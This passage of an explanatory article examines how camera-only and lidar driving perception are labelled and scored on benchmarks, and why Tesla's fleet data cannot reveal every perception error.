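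The test cars next appeared in Plano, near Dallas, in late 2025. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Robotaxi Testing Expands* explains that such cars confirm whether the cameras perceive the surroundings as accurately as lidar does. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi heads to a new major Texas city* adds that Tesla has also used them to test new versions of FSD before release. Neither outlet attributes these claims to anyone at Tesla. In June 2026, photographs showed a Tesla Semi, an electric lorry, in California with beams and extra sensors attached. The Driven's *Tesla Semi electric truck spotted with self-driving validation tech* relies on X users' interpretations of the pictures to identify the equipment.

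The photographs show that Tesla kept driving cars with lidar after Musk's reply, and the timing is consistent with Tesla checking its cameras before opening a new area. They don't show what Tesla does with the data, which it could also be using to make maps, collect training examples or calibrate its cameras. They also don't show that Tesla ran a check in every city, or what it would do if the cameras failed one.

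### Labelling video by hand

Tesla has few reference cars but millions of customer cars, so it has a strong reason to produce labels from video alone. At Tesla's AI Day in August 2021, Andrej Karpathy explained why it wasn't enough for people to draw labels on images. According to the transcript of *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), the network's kerb lines looked "great" in the image but were too poor to drive on once the software projected them onto the ground, because projection needs an extremely accurate distance for every pixel. The network therefore had to produce its output in three dimensions, which required three-dimensional labels.

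People find such labels hard to draw from video alone. In Scale AI's comparison, the boxes labellers drew from video overlapped the ones drawn with lidar by 32.1% on average. A perfect match is 100%, and Scale normally aims for at least 90%.

If the box drawn around a 4.8-metre-long car has exactly the right size and direction but is 2.5 metres too far forward, it overlaps the true box by 32%. For a 90% overlap, it could be at most 25 centimetres too far forward. The average error in direction was 10.8 degrees, about 9 by day and nearly 13 at night. That error alone would leave a car's box with an overlap of about 75%, so most of the shortfall must come from wrong positions and sizes. In one example, the video-only box around a minivan was too long and left out an entire side of the vehicle. The labeller couldn't see where the sloping, rounded rear corner was, and guessed.

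Scale sells labelled data, so it gains when developers believe that labels are hard to produce and worth paying for. It also chose the scenes and treated its own lidar-and-video boxes as the truth. The direction of the result is still believable, because it matches the geometry and Karpathy's account. But Scale's figures don't apply to the automated method that Tesla presented two years later.

### Hindsight from video alone

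That method is hindsight labelling without lidar. It starts from clips of 45 seconds to a minute, which come from customers' cars or Tesla's engineering cars. Each clip contains video, satellite positions, inertial readings and odometry, the record of how far and in what direction the car moved. Tesla then runs many neural networks over the clip on its servers, according to Ashok Elluswamy, as reported in CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021).

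These networks don't have to run in real time. In December 2021, Karpathy showed the output of new networks that were "too raw to run in the car" but could feed the labelling software, Electrek (2021) reported. People were still involved, since Tesla was training those networks on more than 100,000 carefully labelled examples.

The car's own movement makes the distance estimate more accurate. In the earlier two-camera example, the error is 6.3 metres for a lorry standing 100 metres ahead, but only 0.25 metres at 20 metres. After the car has driven 80 metres closer, the software can measure the remaining 20 metres well and add back the 80. If the odometry is off by 1%, that adds 0.8 metres of error, so the estimate of the original distance is accurate to within about a metre. The software can then label the first frame with this corrected distance and use it to train the car's network to estimate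 the distance of a lorry 100 metres away.

Tesla also combined clips from different cars that had driven the same street. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) describes how this helped to label fixed features such as walls, barriers and the road surface, and how the software used past and future frames to follow things that were briefly hidden. Combining several trips can fill in a kerb that a parked car covered on one of them, but not a pedestrian who was there on only one trip.

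Automation makes it possible to label datasets this large. At ten seconds per object, labelling the six billion objects in Tesla's 2021 training videos by hand would take one person more than 8,000 working years. According to TechTalks, Tesla instead had neural networks run each video backwards and forwards, with help from radar data and human reviewers.

Hindsight can also be applied to lidar recordings, as Motional does. Waymo (2021) used an offline model of this kind to label a public dataset for research on predicting how road users move. The relevant comparison is therefore between camera-only and lidar-based labeling when both use hindsight.

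| Situation | Hindsight from video | Hindsight with lidar |
|---|---|---|
| A van hides a pedestrian for a second | Earlier and later frames fill the gap | Earlier and later frames fill the gap |
| The test car approaches and passes a stopped lorry | Late frames give the early distance to about a metre | Lidar measures the distance throughout |
| A car stays 100 metres ahead for the whole clip | No frame offers a closer view, so the distance stays uncertain | Lidar measures the distance throughout |
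| A rider in dark clothes stays in shadow | The rider may be missing from every frame | Echoes show that something is there |
| A traffic light changes | The images show the colour | Lidar needs the images for the colour |
| Thick dust covers the road throughout | The label may miss people | The label may miss people |

Collecting data wherever the system will drive is the hardest condition for reference cars to meet, and the one that video labels meet best. Tesla's 2021 training set contained a million ten-second videos, or nearly 2,800 hours, while TruckDrive's recordings total about 20 hours. Customers' cars also drive in places and weather where no developer would think to send a test car.

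Video-only labels are not independent of the camera system they are used to judge. Reviewing the whole clip can correct an error that some frame exposes, but not one that all the frames share. This is acceptable for training, because the network still learns a great deal from the labeled objects. For evaluation the missing objects matter most, and a video-only label leaves out the same dark rider that the car missed.

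Tesla could measure this gap with its validation cars. Each drive records both the video used for hindsight labels and the lidar points used to check them, so Tesla could label the same streets by both methods and count the people who appear only in the lidar labels.

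## How detectors are scored, and errors in the ground truth itself

To score a detector against ground truth, software has to match the detector's reported boxes to real objects. Benchmarks use different matching rules, and under some of them a car that a camera-only detector clearly detected counts as missed.

### Matching a box to an object

KITTI, the oldest of the large driving benchmarks, matches boxes by their overlap, as Cao and colleagues did, but requires more of it. The benchmark's website, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, gives the minimum overlap as 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists.

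Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is straight ahead, and the detector gets everything right except that it places the car 1 metre too far away. The predicted and true boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 5.5, so they overlap by 64%, which is below the 70% KITTI requires for a car. If the predicted box is 3 metres too far away, the overlap is 1.5 / 7.5, or 20%. For a car 60 metres away, 3 metres is an error of only 5%. KITTI's rule allows an error of about 80 centimetres for this car, and 23 centimetres for a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 metres square.

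A failed match counts against the detector twice, as a missed object and as a false alarm.

The nuScenes benchmark instead measures the distance along the ground between the centres of the two boxes. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) chose this rule partly because a small error in position leaves a pedestrian's box with no overlap, which makes camera detectors hard to compare. The benchmark applies four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and averages the results. The car placed 3 metres too far away passes only the 4-metre limit, so it gets partial credit.

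Caesar and colleagues scored the same detectors under KITTI's overlap rule and under a 2-metre limit on centre distance. Under the overlap rule, none of them scored above zero on pedestrians or bicycles. Under the distance limit, a camera detector called MonoDIS beat both lidar detectors on bicycles, whose thin frames return few lidar points. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) applied KITTI's scoring to nuScenes recordings and nuScenes's scoring to KITTI recordings, and found that the difference in scoring was the main reason why different kinds of camera detector lead on the two benchmarks.

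Neither rule works well for long vehicles. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) describes a case in which the detector finds only the rear end of a lorry. If the lorry is 16 metres long and the box covers its last 8 metres, the centres are 4 metres apart and the match fails at every nuScenes limit. Yet the detector has correctly located the part of the lorry that a car behind could hit. The nuScenes rule also matches boxes only within a class, so a lorry reported as a bus in the right place counts as one miss and one false alarm.

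### From matches to mean average precision

A detector's recall is the share of real objects it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Both depend on the confidence threshold, so the benchmark lowers the threshold step by step and records both at each step. This invented example has four real cars and five reported boxes, which the scorer adds from most to least confident.

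| Boxes counted so far | Newest box correct? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | no | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | no | 75% | 60% |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A simple version, used here, averages the precision at the point where the detector found each car, counting zero for the car it never found: (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4 = 69%. If the fourth box were 3 metres too far away, an overlap rule would reject it and the score would fall to 50%.

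Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over all object classes, and in nuScenes also over the four distance limits. The ten nuScenes classes have equal weight, so traffic cones count as much as cars.

The way a benchmark samples the precision-recall curve can distort the score. Until 2019, KITTI averaged precision at 11 levels of recall, beginning with zero. One correct, confident box scored 100% at the zero level, and therefore 1/11, or about 9%, overall. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) pointed out that this was more than some published camera detectors had achieved on the whole dataset. KITTI changed to 40 levels that October.

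Mean average precision gives no credit for measuring speed or direction correctly, so nuScenes also publishes its own detection score:

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over five kinds of error) / 10

The five errors concern position, size, direction, speed and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. In 2019 the camera-only detector MonoDIS and the lidar detector PointPillars had almost the same mAP, 30.4% and 30.5%, but their detection scores were 38.4% and 45.3%. MonoDIS's position estimates were off by 74 centimetres on average, compared with 52 for PointPillars, and its speed estimates by 1.55 metres a second, compared with 0.32. The formula caps each error at 1, so a speed error of 1.55 metres a second lowers the score no more than an error of 10 would.

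### Forgiving errors in distance

Waymo has used a rule that is much more lenient toward camera detectors. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) bases the rule on the observation that most of a camera detector's position error lies along the line of sight and grows with distance. The rule allows a distance error of up to 10% of the object's true distance, or 5 metres for an object 50 metres away, with a minimum allowance for close objects. If the reported box is within the allowance, the scorer slides it along the line of sight to the correct distance, then measures the overlap, which must exceed 50% for vehicles and 30% for pedestrians and cyclists.

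The car reported at 63 metres when it is really at 60 therefore counts as found. A second version of the score, LET-3D-APL, reduces the credit in proportion to the error. The 3-metre error is half of the 6 metres allowed, so the report counts as half correct and half a false alarm. Waymo used LET-3D-APL to rank entries in a camera-only contest in 2022.

The table gives scores for two lidar detectors and two camera detectors on the same recordings, in per cent.

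| Detector | Sensor | Vehicles, strict overlap | Vehicles, 10% allowance | Vehicles, reduced credit | Pedestrians, strict overlap | Pedestrians, 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWFormer | Lidar | 89.0 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 78.6 | 80.7 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 62.7 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 50.7 | 82.9 | 68.8 | 22.3 | 71.1 |
| MV-FCOS3D++ | Camera | 45.6 | 82.1 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 63.0 |

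With the allowance, the gap between the better lidar detector and the better camera detector shrinks from 38 points to 7 for vehicles and from 64 points to 16 for pedestrians. So the cameras had found most of the objects they were scored as missing under the strict rule, but had put them at the wrong distance. Both camera detectors also overtook PointPillars, an old design by 2022, but not SWFormer. For vehicles more than 50 metres away, the better camera result was 66.1% and SWFormer's was 79.7%.

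The allowance is fair if the question is whether the cameras saw the object. A strict overlap score treats a car that reports an obstacle at 63 metres when it is at 60 the same as a car that reports nothing, though only the first will start to slow down. Researchers at CMU similarly proposed that the nuScenes limits grow with distance, because a camera detector's boxes at 50 to 80 metres looked good to them but scored badly.

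The allowance can hide danger because it treats overestimates and underestimates of distance the same. In the earlier braking example, an obstacle 8 metres closer than calculated meant a collision at about 38 kilometres an hour if the car braked at the last moment. The obstacle was 80 metres away, so the error is 10%, the limit of what LET-3D-AP allows. A box 8 metres too close would only have made the car brake early. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that rejects a match if the detector puts the object's nearest surface more than half a metre too far away, but doesn't apply this limit when the detector puts it too close. Half a metre is a sensible margin for a car stopping behind another one, but it seems too strict at 80 metres, where the car still has time to correct its estimate.

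Distance errors also matter more for objects off to the side than for those straight ahead. If a pedestrian is 60 metres away at 45 degrees to the car's path, and the detector reports them 3 metres too far away, it places them 2.1 metres too far to the side. That may be enough to move them from the road to the pavement. The same error for a car directly ahead leaves it in the correct lane.

### Cameras, lidar and both together in 2026

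Cao and colleagues report a mean average precision on nuScenes of 55.0% for the camera detector StreamPETR and 65.5% for the lidar detector TransFusion-L. The four detectors that combine camera and lidar score between 67.3% and 72.1%. Adding lidar to cameras therefore raises the score by roughly 12 to 17 points, while adding cameras to lidar raises it by roughly 2 to 7.

In the 2019 nuScenes contest, the best camera entry scored 30.4% and the best lidar entry 52.8%. The gap has since roughly halved, from 22 points to 10.5, though the comparison is approximate because the two sets of scores come from different parts of the dataset. Cao and colleagues also used published detectors that are a few years old, and stronger ones exist. In HyperAI's *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes*, a copy of the leaderboard from 2025, the top detector combines camera and lidar and scores 77%. None of these figures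 applies to the software in a Tesla or a Waymo, since neither company enters its production system.

The KITTI leaderboard shows that much of the camera's deficit comes from estimating distance. A single-camera method scores 95.0% at drawing flat boxes around cars in the image, close to the 98.1% scored by the best method of any kind. For placing three-dimensional boxes, the best single-camera method listed in *3D Object Detection on KITTI Cars Moderate* scores about 21%. That listing is a third-party copy and probably out of date, but newer methods would have to score several times higher to change this conclusion.

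Scores from different leaderboards aren't comparable because their rules differ. The nuScenes rules let a detector use only the last half second of data. The length of that window matters, since PointPillars improved from 21.9% to 28.8% when Caesar and colleagues gave it ten lidar sweeps instead of one. Waymo's leaderboard lets entrants use any number of past and future frames, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), though a car on the road has no future frames. About a fifth of nuScenes entries also use outside training data.

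Both older benchmarks mostly test short distances. KITTI leaves out cars less than 25 pixels tall, and at its focal length of roughly 720 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall appears that small at about 43 metres. nuScenes scores vehicles only out to 50 metres. The TruckDrive results showed that cameras trail lidar by much more at highway distances.

### Objects that no laser pulse hit

These scores are only as reliable as the labels, which in the public benchmarks come largely from lidar. Fong and colleagues, who include some of the creators of nuScenes, explain that the dataset leaves out objects without a lidar or radar echo because they are probably hidden or distant. MMDetection3D, a widely used toolkit for building detectors, also generally treats a box without a lidar or radar point as invalid.

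Excluding objects that return no lidar echo from the benchmark favours lidar. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are present and 30 of them return no echo, perhaps because they are small and far away. The lidar detector finds 873 of the other 970 and none of the 30. Its true miss rate is 12.7%, but the benchmark gives 10% because it leaves out the 30. If a camera detector finds 20 of the 30, the scorer counts those correct detections as false alarms.

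Fong and colleagues identify a bias in the same direction, which they consider unfair to camera-only detectors. Objects that the lidar or radar detected but the cameras couldn't see count as misses for these detectors. The lidar on the nuScenes cars is 56 to 93 centimetres from the cameras, according to *LET-3D-AP*, so it can sometimes detect objects that an obstacle hides from the cameras.

Whether a detector should lose points for objects outside its view depends on what the test is for. Hoss argues that it shouldn't if only the software is under test. If the test also covers the sensors, the reference has to be good enough to expose their limits. For example, if the lidar detected a child whom the camera couldn't, leaving the child out of the reference would hide a difference that a buyer or regulator wants to know about.

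Objects that neither cameras nor lidar detected, such as a pedestrian behind a van, are missing from the labels unless a labeller added them from other frames. Their absence makes every detector look better and the two sensors' misses look more independent than they are, because it removes cases where both fail for the same reason.

### Labels in the wrong place

Imperfect synchronisation also shifts labels based on lidar away from where the camera photographed the objects. *LET-3D-AP* puts the gap between laser and camera at up to 12.5 milliseconds in KITTI and about 5 in nuScenes. An oncoming car closing at 30 metres a second gets 37 centimetres closer in 12.5 milliseconds, almost half of the 80 centimetres that KITTI's overlap rule allows. Lidar detectors avoid this error because their input and labels have the same timing. Waymo removed it from its dataset in 2022 by calculating where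 each box was when the photograph was taken.

Calibration errors cause a similar bias. Fong and colleagues report that sensor alignment deteriorates over time, so they checked every drive by projecting lidar points onto the images and corrected systematic errors by hand. They gave up on publishing lidar data with nuImages, a later image collection, partly because their calibration procedures had changed during the recording.

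A small error in a camera's assumed angle can cause a large error in estimated distance. A camera 1.5 metres above a flat road sees the base of a car 50 metres away at 1.72 degrees below the horizon. If the camera has tilted by 0.1 degrees, the car can appear to be 53 metres away. Van Dijk and de Croon found that one network judged distance mainly by height in the picture, and such a network would make this mistake. A lidar detector needs no camera calibration, and its labels are in its own coordinates. But cameras on customers' cars can also drift out of alignment, so this part of the penalty reflects a real weakness of camera-only driving, at least where the car doesn't correct for the drift.

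### Labels that people got wrong

Scale AI labelled nuScenes and checked the labels in several rounds, but it hasn't documented those checks. The dataset's team then reviewed each object's position, direction and size, and found several missing labels when it watched videos of the labelled scenes. Fong and colleagues don't say how many labels were missing, or how often two labellers would disagree on the same scene.

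Labels at long range involve some guesswork. When an object had no lidar data, the nuScenes labellers took its sideways position and size from the camera and its distance from radar. They often couldn't see how long a vehicle was, so they used the typical length for its type. A guess that is 2 metres too short moves the centre of the box by 1 metre, even if the rear end is placed exactly right. A camera detector that has learned the same typical lengths will make the same error, so the scoring may slightly favour cameras.

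KITTI gives a rough idea of how common labelling errors are. People did not recognise the objects in about 2% of the boxes in its hardest category, so the benchmark's organisers put the highest achievable recall there at 98%. That error rate hardly affects a comparison between detectors that score 55% and 65%, but it makes the labels useless for checking whether a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, because the wrong labels would outnumber the misses by 200 to one.

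Hoss recommends that developers publish statistics on how accurate their labels are, and notes that this requires a "reference of the reference", a more accurate measurement to check the labels against. That measurement could come from a second team labelling the same scenes or from a closed test site.

### Rare objects

Public benchmarks contain few examples of some objects that matter most for safety. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest, compared with 36 times in KITTI. The nuScenes detection benchmark scores only 10 of the 23 labelled classes. The others include animals, wheelchairs and debris, so a detector could miss all of these without lowering its score.

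Rare objects can favour either cameras or lidar. Lidar may return a cluster of points from a mattress, but the detector still has to learn to recognise it. An image of the mattress contains colour and texture, and image networks can learn from huge collections of ordinary photographs as well as from driving data. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used one such network, trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs, to propose rare or small objects that the lidar part of its detector might have missed. Combining this network with lidar gave large gains on rare classes. The result suggests that better training data will help cameras more than lidar, though FOMO-3D still used lidar to locate the objects.

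The missing echoes and the timing and calibration errors all lower camera scores, so some of the 10.5-point gap on nuScenes probably comes from the benchmark. The small share of night and bad-weather driving may raise camera scores, since cameras capture the least information in the dark. Only 11.6% of nuScenes frames are from night drives and 19.4% from rain.

### Scoring the driving

A detector can have a perfect mAP and still make a car drive badly. Tanaka and colleagues showed this with nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator for testing driving software. They gave a planning program the true boxes, as a perfect detector would, but delayed or rotated them. The car's driving score in simulation fell as the delay or rotation increased, while mAP stayed at 100%. A car closing at 15 metres a second gets 7.5 metres closer in half a second, but mAP doesn't account for processing time because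 it compares the boxes with the scene at the moment the sensors recorded it.

mAP also can't distinguish a pedestrian missed for one frame from one missed for three seconds, though the longer miss matters more. The nuScenes tracking benchmark therefore also records the longest gap in each object's track. In 2019 the camera detector MonoDIS lost track of objects more often than the two lidar detectors, but its longest gaps were shorter. Caesar and colleagues thought this might mean that camera methods are less likely to miss an object for a long time.

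PKL, a measure that nuScenes added in 2020, scores a detector by how much its mistakes change the driving plan. It runs the same planning program on the detector's boxes and on the human labels, and measures how different the two plans are. A score of zero means that the detector's mistakes did not change the plan.

Newer benchmarks score the path the software chooses instead of its boxes. In NAVSIM, released in 2024, a driving network receives sensor data from a moment in a real drive and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then checks whether the car would hit anyone or leave the road, and how much progress it would make. Other road users move as they did in the recording, so they don't react to the car.

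When NAVSIM was released, the TransFuser network scored about 84 out of 100 with cameras and lidar, and a version without lidar scored almost exactly the same. A human driver scored about 95, and camera-only entries have since passed 90.

This is the best benchmark evidence for the camera-only side, but it is weak evidence of how systems handle rare dangers. A network given no sensor data, only the car's own movement and a direction such as "turn left", scored about 66. Much of the score therefore depends on ordinary driving that requires little perception, and an entry can miss a pedestrian without losing points if its path doesn't cross the pedestrian's.

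NAVSIM's labels also come from cars with both cameras and lidar. Motional recorded the drives for its nuPlan dataset and used offline software to produce boxes around objects. The simulation checks for collisions against those boxes, so it does not penalize a path through a pedestrian whom the software missed.

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, released in 2025, concentrates on rare situations. It contains about 4,000 clips of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras and no lidar data. People rated several possible paths for the car in each scene, and a network scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. The score therefore depends more on human judgement than on lidar boxes, although Waymo recorded the clips with its usual lidar-equipped cars. Because every entrant gets only camera images, the results can be used to compare camera-only networks with each other, but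 not to measure how much better they would drive with lidar.

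## Which perception errors a camera-only fleet can record

Labels made from video omit anyone the cameras missed in every frame. But Tesla's customers drive so many miles that their cars might expose such errors in another way. The argument from scale is that millions of cars sooner or later encounter every rare situation, so the fleet data they send back (video, driving records and event reports) can both train the network and prove it safe.

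In January 2026, Musk estimated that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of training data because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek noted that his earlier figure was 6 billion. Carscoops reported that Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles with FSD in May and were adding about 29 million a day, but that Tesla still had no unsupervised version for their cars.

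The argument combines a claim about training with a claim about evaluation. Training only requires the cars to supply good examples of rare situations, while evaluation requires them to record the software's errors, so that we can tell how often it gets those situations wrong. For example, a fleet can drive past a thousand cyclists in the dark and miss ten of them without recording the misses.

### Finding rare scenes for training

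If a car came across a tyre lying in its lane once every 10 million miles, Tesla's customers would find about three a day. Fifty test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take nearly three years to find one.

The cars can't send back everything they film. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy spoke of "500 years of driving", more than Tesla could store, and listed ways to select from it, including hand-written triggers, small networks that look for particular scenes, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what then happened.

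*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent filed in 2019, explains how such a selection can work. Engineers train a small classifier on perhaps 100 to 1,000 images of something such as tyres in the road, and send it to the cars wirelessly. It runs alongside the driving network and scores each image using the output of one of that network's intermediate layers. The car uploads the images if the score passes a threshold and other conditions hold, for example that the car has sent nothing for 30 minutes. People then discard the false matches and label the rest for training.

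According to the patent, the classifier can miss a tyre seen from an unfamiliar angle. The patent's solution is that once enough cars have sent images from one slip road, the server can make every car passing there upload images, whatever its classifier detects. This works for a tyre that lies there all morning, but not for a pedestrian who crossed once.

A patent may describe designs that are not in use, but Tesla's public account in 2021 was similar. Its cars were running 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021). Engineers ran a new network silently in customers' cars, turned its wrong predictions into tests, collected similar examples and retrained it. They repeated this seven times. TechTalks reported that Karpathy doubted software could write the triggers itself, because general triggers "will not correctly represent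 the error modes". For example, a person had to realise that tunnel exits were difficult before the cars could look for them.

In 2021, Weinberger expected diminishing benefits from more data, and Pollefeys told IEEE Spectrum that pursuing near-perfect reliability that way was "doomed to fail". At the time, owners were posting videos of Teslas that failed to detect concrete pillars in the middle of the road. Five years later, Tesla runs driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy showed the software handling narrow mountain roads in China and said Tesla had shipped it there without any Chinese training data. Elluswamy chose the clips, and larger networks and faster computers explain some of the progress. Even so, the claim about training has held up better than its critics expected.

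### Five signs of an error

For evaluation, a car without lidar can reveal an error through five kinds of signal.

| Signal | What sets it off | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The driver brakes, steers or switches the system off | Whether the software had made a mistake at all |
| Collision | The car hits something | Whether the software missed the object, misplaced it or reacted badly |
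| Later frames | An object first appears very close, or its reported position jumps | Whether something had hidden the object until then |
| Shadow mode | Two software versions disagree, or the software and the driver do | Which of them was right |
| Human review | A person watches the clip and finds a mistake | Whether anything was there that the video doesn't show |

Takeovers are the richest source of recorded perception errors. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the car got too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the person at the wheel intervened. Tesla then replayed the clip in simulation with newer software and checked that the car gave the pedestrian more room.

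But there are too many takeovers for people to review them all. Miller cites outside estimates of 0.05 to 0.10 takeovers per mile for 2023 and 2024. At the lower rate, 29 million miles a day would produce 1.45 million takeovers. Tesla's labelling office in Utah had about 300 workers in mid-2025, according to Reuters (2026), so each would have to watch more than 4,800 clips a day. Newer software needs fewer takeovers, but even a hundredth of that rate would give each worker 48 clips a day on top of other work. Software therefore has to decide which takeovers a person looks at.

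A justified takeover also doesn't show what went wrong. Miller argues that with an end-to-end network, engineers can't tell whether it missed a pedestrian or saw them and chose a bad path. Elluswamy replies that engineers can ask the same network to output objects, traffic lights, a 3D reconstruction or an explanation in words. This helps, but a network can list the objects correctly and still base its steering on something else. Tesla also makes its reconstructions from camera images alone, so they won't contain a pedestrian the cameras didn't record.

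Collisions are clearer evidence of a problem, but Tesla's data doesn't include all of them. According to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30. If a driver sees the danger, switches FSD off and hits something six seconds later, Tesla's figures leave out the crash. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. NHTSA's rule doesn't require companies to report near-misses.

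### What shadow mode compares

In shadow mode, a network in a customer's car makes predictions without controlling the car. Musk originally described it as a way to count false positives and false negatives, according to a press report quoted in *Sure about that?*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum. The car would log each moment when the software would have acted and compare that action with what the driver did.

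By 2021 Tesla was comparing the silent network with the older network, the driver's behaviour and the radar. Radar was the only one that didn't depend on light, and Tesla was already removing it from new cars.

Comparing two camera networks works well for ranking them. Suppose that among 10,000 pedestrians the old version misses 30 and the new one misses 20, including 15 that both miss. The versions then disagree about 20 pedestrians, 15 missed only by the old version and 5 missed only by the new one. Engineers would rightly conclude that the new version is better, but they would learn of only 5 of its 20 misses, because the two versions agree on the other 15.

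Comparing the network's output with the driver's actions leaves a similar gap. If the network misses a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and the driver sees the pedestrian but correctly keeps going, the two agree, just as they would on an empty road, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

### Four errors and the traces they leave

A Tesla is travelling at 20 metres a second on an unlit road where a car has broken down without lights. Its software first detects the car at 50 metres, so the Tesla has to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop in time. The hard braking flags the clip as worth examining. Because the broken-down car didn't move, offline software can work out where it was in every earlier frame and count each of those frames as a miss. Engineers still have to check that nothing was blocking the view in those frames.

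On another street, a pedestrian in dark clothes waits at the kerb. The software never reports the pedestrian, and an older version running silently misses the pedestrian too. The Tesla passes a metre and a half away, the pedestrian crosses behind it, and the driver never touches the controls. A person might find the pedestrian in the video, but nothing prompts the car to upload it, so the error goes unrecorded. Tesla could have people check random clips, but Elluswamy says that most of a random sample is "boring highway driving". According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 on cars with Tesla's newer computer were on highways.

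Some recorded takeovers involve no software error, such as when a driver brakes to pull into a free parking space. Engineers need to filter out these cases, but a careless filter will also remove real errors. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian the software didn't report, the software's output shows the driver braking on an empty road, just as it does in the parking case. Engineers can tell the two apart only from the video, and only if the pedestrian is visible in it.

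Finally, a lorry stays 80 metres ahead of the Tesla on a highway. It is smaller than the network assumes, so the network places it at 88 metres. The offline software that labels the clip learned typical sizes from similar video and also places it at 88. The gap never closes, so no later frame corrects either estimate. Tesmanian's *Level 5 autonomy* describes a Tesla patent application that covers this way of making "ground truth" from a time series of data recorded by the car's own sensors. Comparing the network with the label gives an error of zero, although the Tesla is following 8 metres closer than its software calculates, and nobody notices unless the lorry brakes hard.

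### Ten times the miles

More driving doesn't reveal errors that leave no trace in the fleet data, such as the pedestrian at the kerb or the misplaced lorry. Suppose Tesla's cars pass a million pedestrians and the software misses 10,000 of them, or 1%, but only one miss in five leads to a takeover, a collision or a correction by later frames. The fleet data then contains 2,000 misses, which suggests a rate of 0.2%. Chance would typically move that count by about 45 in either direction, or 2%. More driving would reduce this variation, but the estimated rate would still be about a fifth of the true one.

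With ten times the miles, the data contains about 20,000 misses, and chance moves the count by only 0.7%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times the data makes it about a third as large. The estimate becomes more precise, but it approaches 0.2% when the true rate is 1%.

The same applies to distances. If single estimates for lorries like this one scatter by 5 metres around a bias of 8 metres, averaging 100 clips reduces the random part to 0.5 metres, and 1,000 clips reduce it to 0.16 metres. The bias is still 8 metres, and if the labels contain it too, Tesla won't see it when comparing the estimates with the labels.

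With more miles, Tesla finds more kinds of error and finds them sooner, which supports the argument that scale helps training. If the software misses a pedestrian in dark clothes who waits at the kerb, the error leaves no trace in the fleet data. But among thousands of such pedestrians a few will step out, some drivers will brake, and Tesla will receive clips of a situation its software handles badly. Scale doesn't solve the problem of evaluation, because turning 2,000 recorded misses into a true rate requires knowing that only one in five leaves a trace, and fleet data doesn't contain that number.

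### What Tesla measures instead

For customer cars, Tesla's European dossier counts collisions and events such as automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration and sharp cornering. Emergency braking happened 74% to 84% less often with FSD on than when people drove Teslas themselves. The dossier doesn't report how many objects the cameras missed.

A lower count of emergency braking events may well mean that FSD gets into fewer dangerous situations. But on a car with only cameras, emergency braking depends on the same images as FSD. If a pedestrian is too faint in those images, FSD doesn't slow down and the emergency braking doesn't trigger either. This common-cause failure lowers the count, so the statistic improves when it should get worse.

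Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for weather, light or traffic, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. It also attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, so the figures measure the software and the driver together.

The dossier's tests on fixed routes come closer to ground truth. In six European cities, Tesla ran more than 230,000 tests at places such as traffic lights, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. Engineers knew in advance where each of these was, so they could tell when the software missed one. The software passed 99.7% of the tests at crossings, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical event. The method works for anything that stays in place, but nobody knew in advance which pedestrians would be near the crossings, so the tests don't show how many the cameras missed.

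### What Tesla's labellers saw

In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Two of the labellers described clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on crossings and the driver took over at the last second. Two others remembered cars nearly hitting children. A group in Palo Alto, known informally as the "trauma team", handled near-misses with pedestrians, and Tesla restricted access to its clips.

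Three former labellers described Teslas hitting animals at speed without braking. The software did not react, and it seems the driver did not either, so probably little marked the clips as unusual until the impact.

Reuters didn't see the videos, and Tesla didn't respond to its questions. The labellers' accounts are still good evidence that the errors happened, but weak evidence of how often, because labellers watch only the clips that managers assign to them, and Tesla has reason to assign the ones in which something went wrong. Seven of the nine told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, but people who spend their days watching its failures can't easily judge how rare those failures are.

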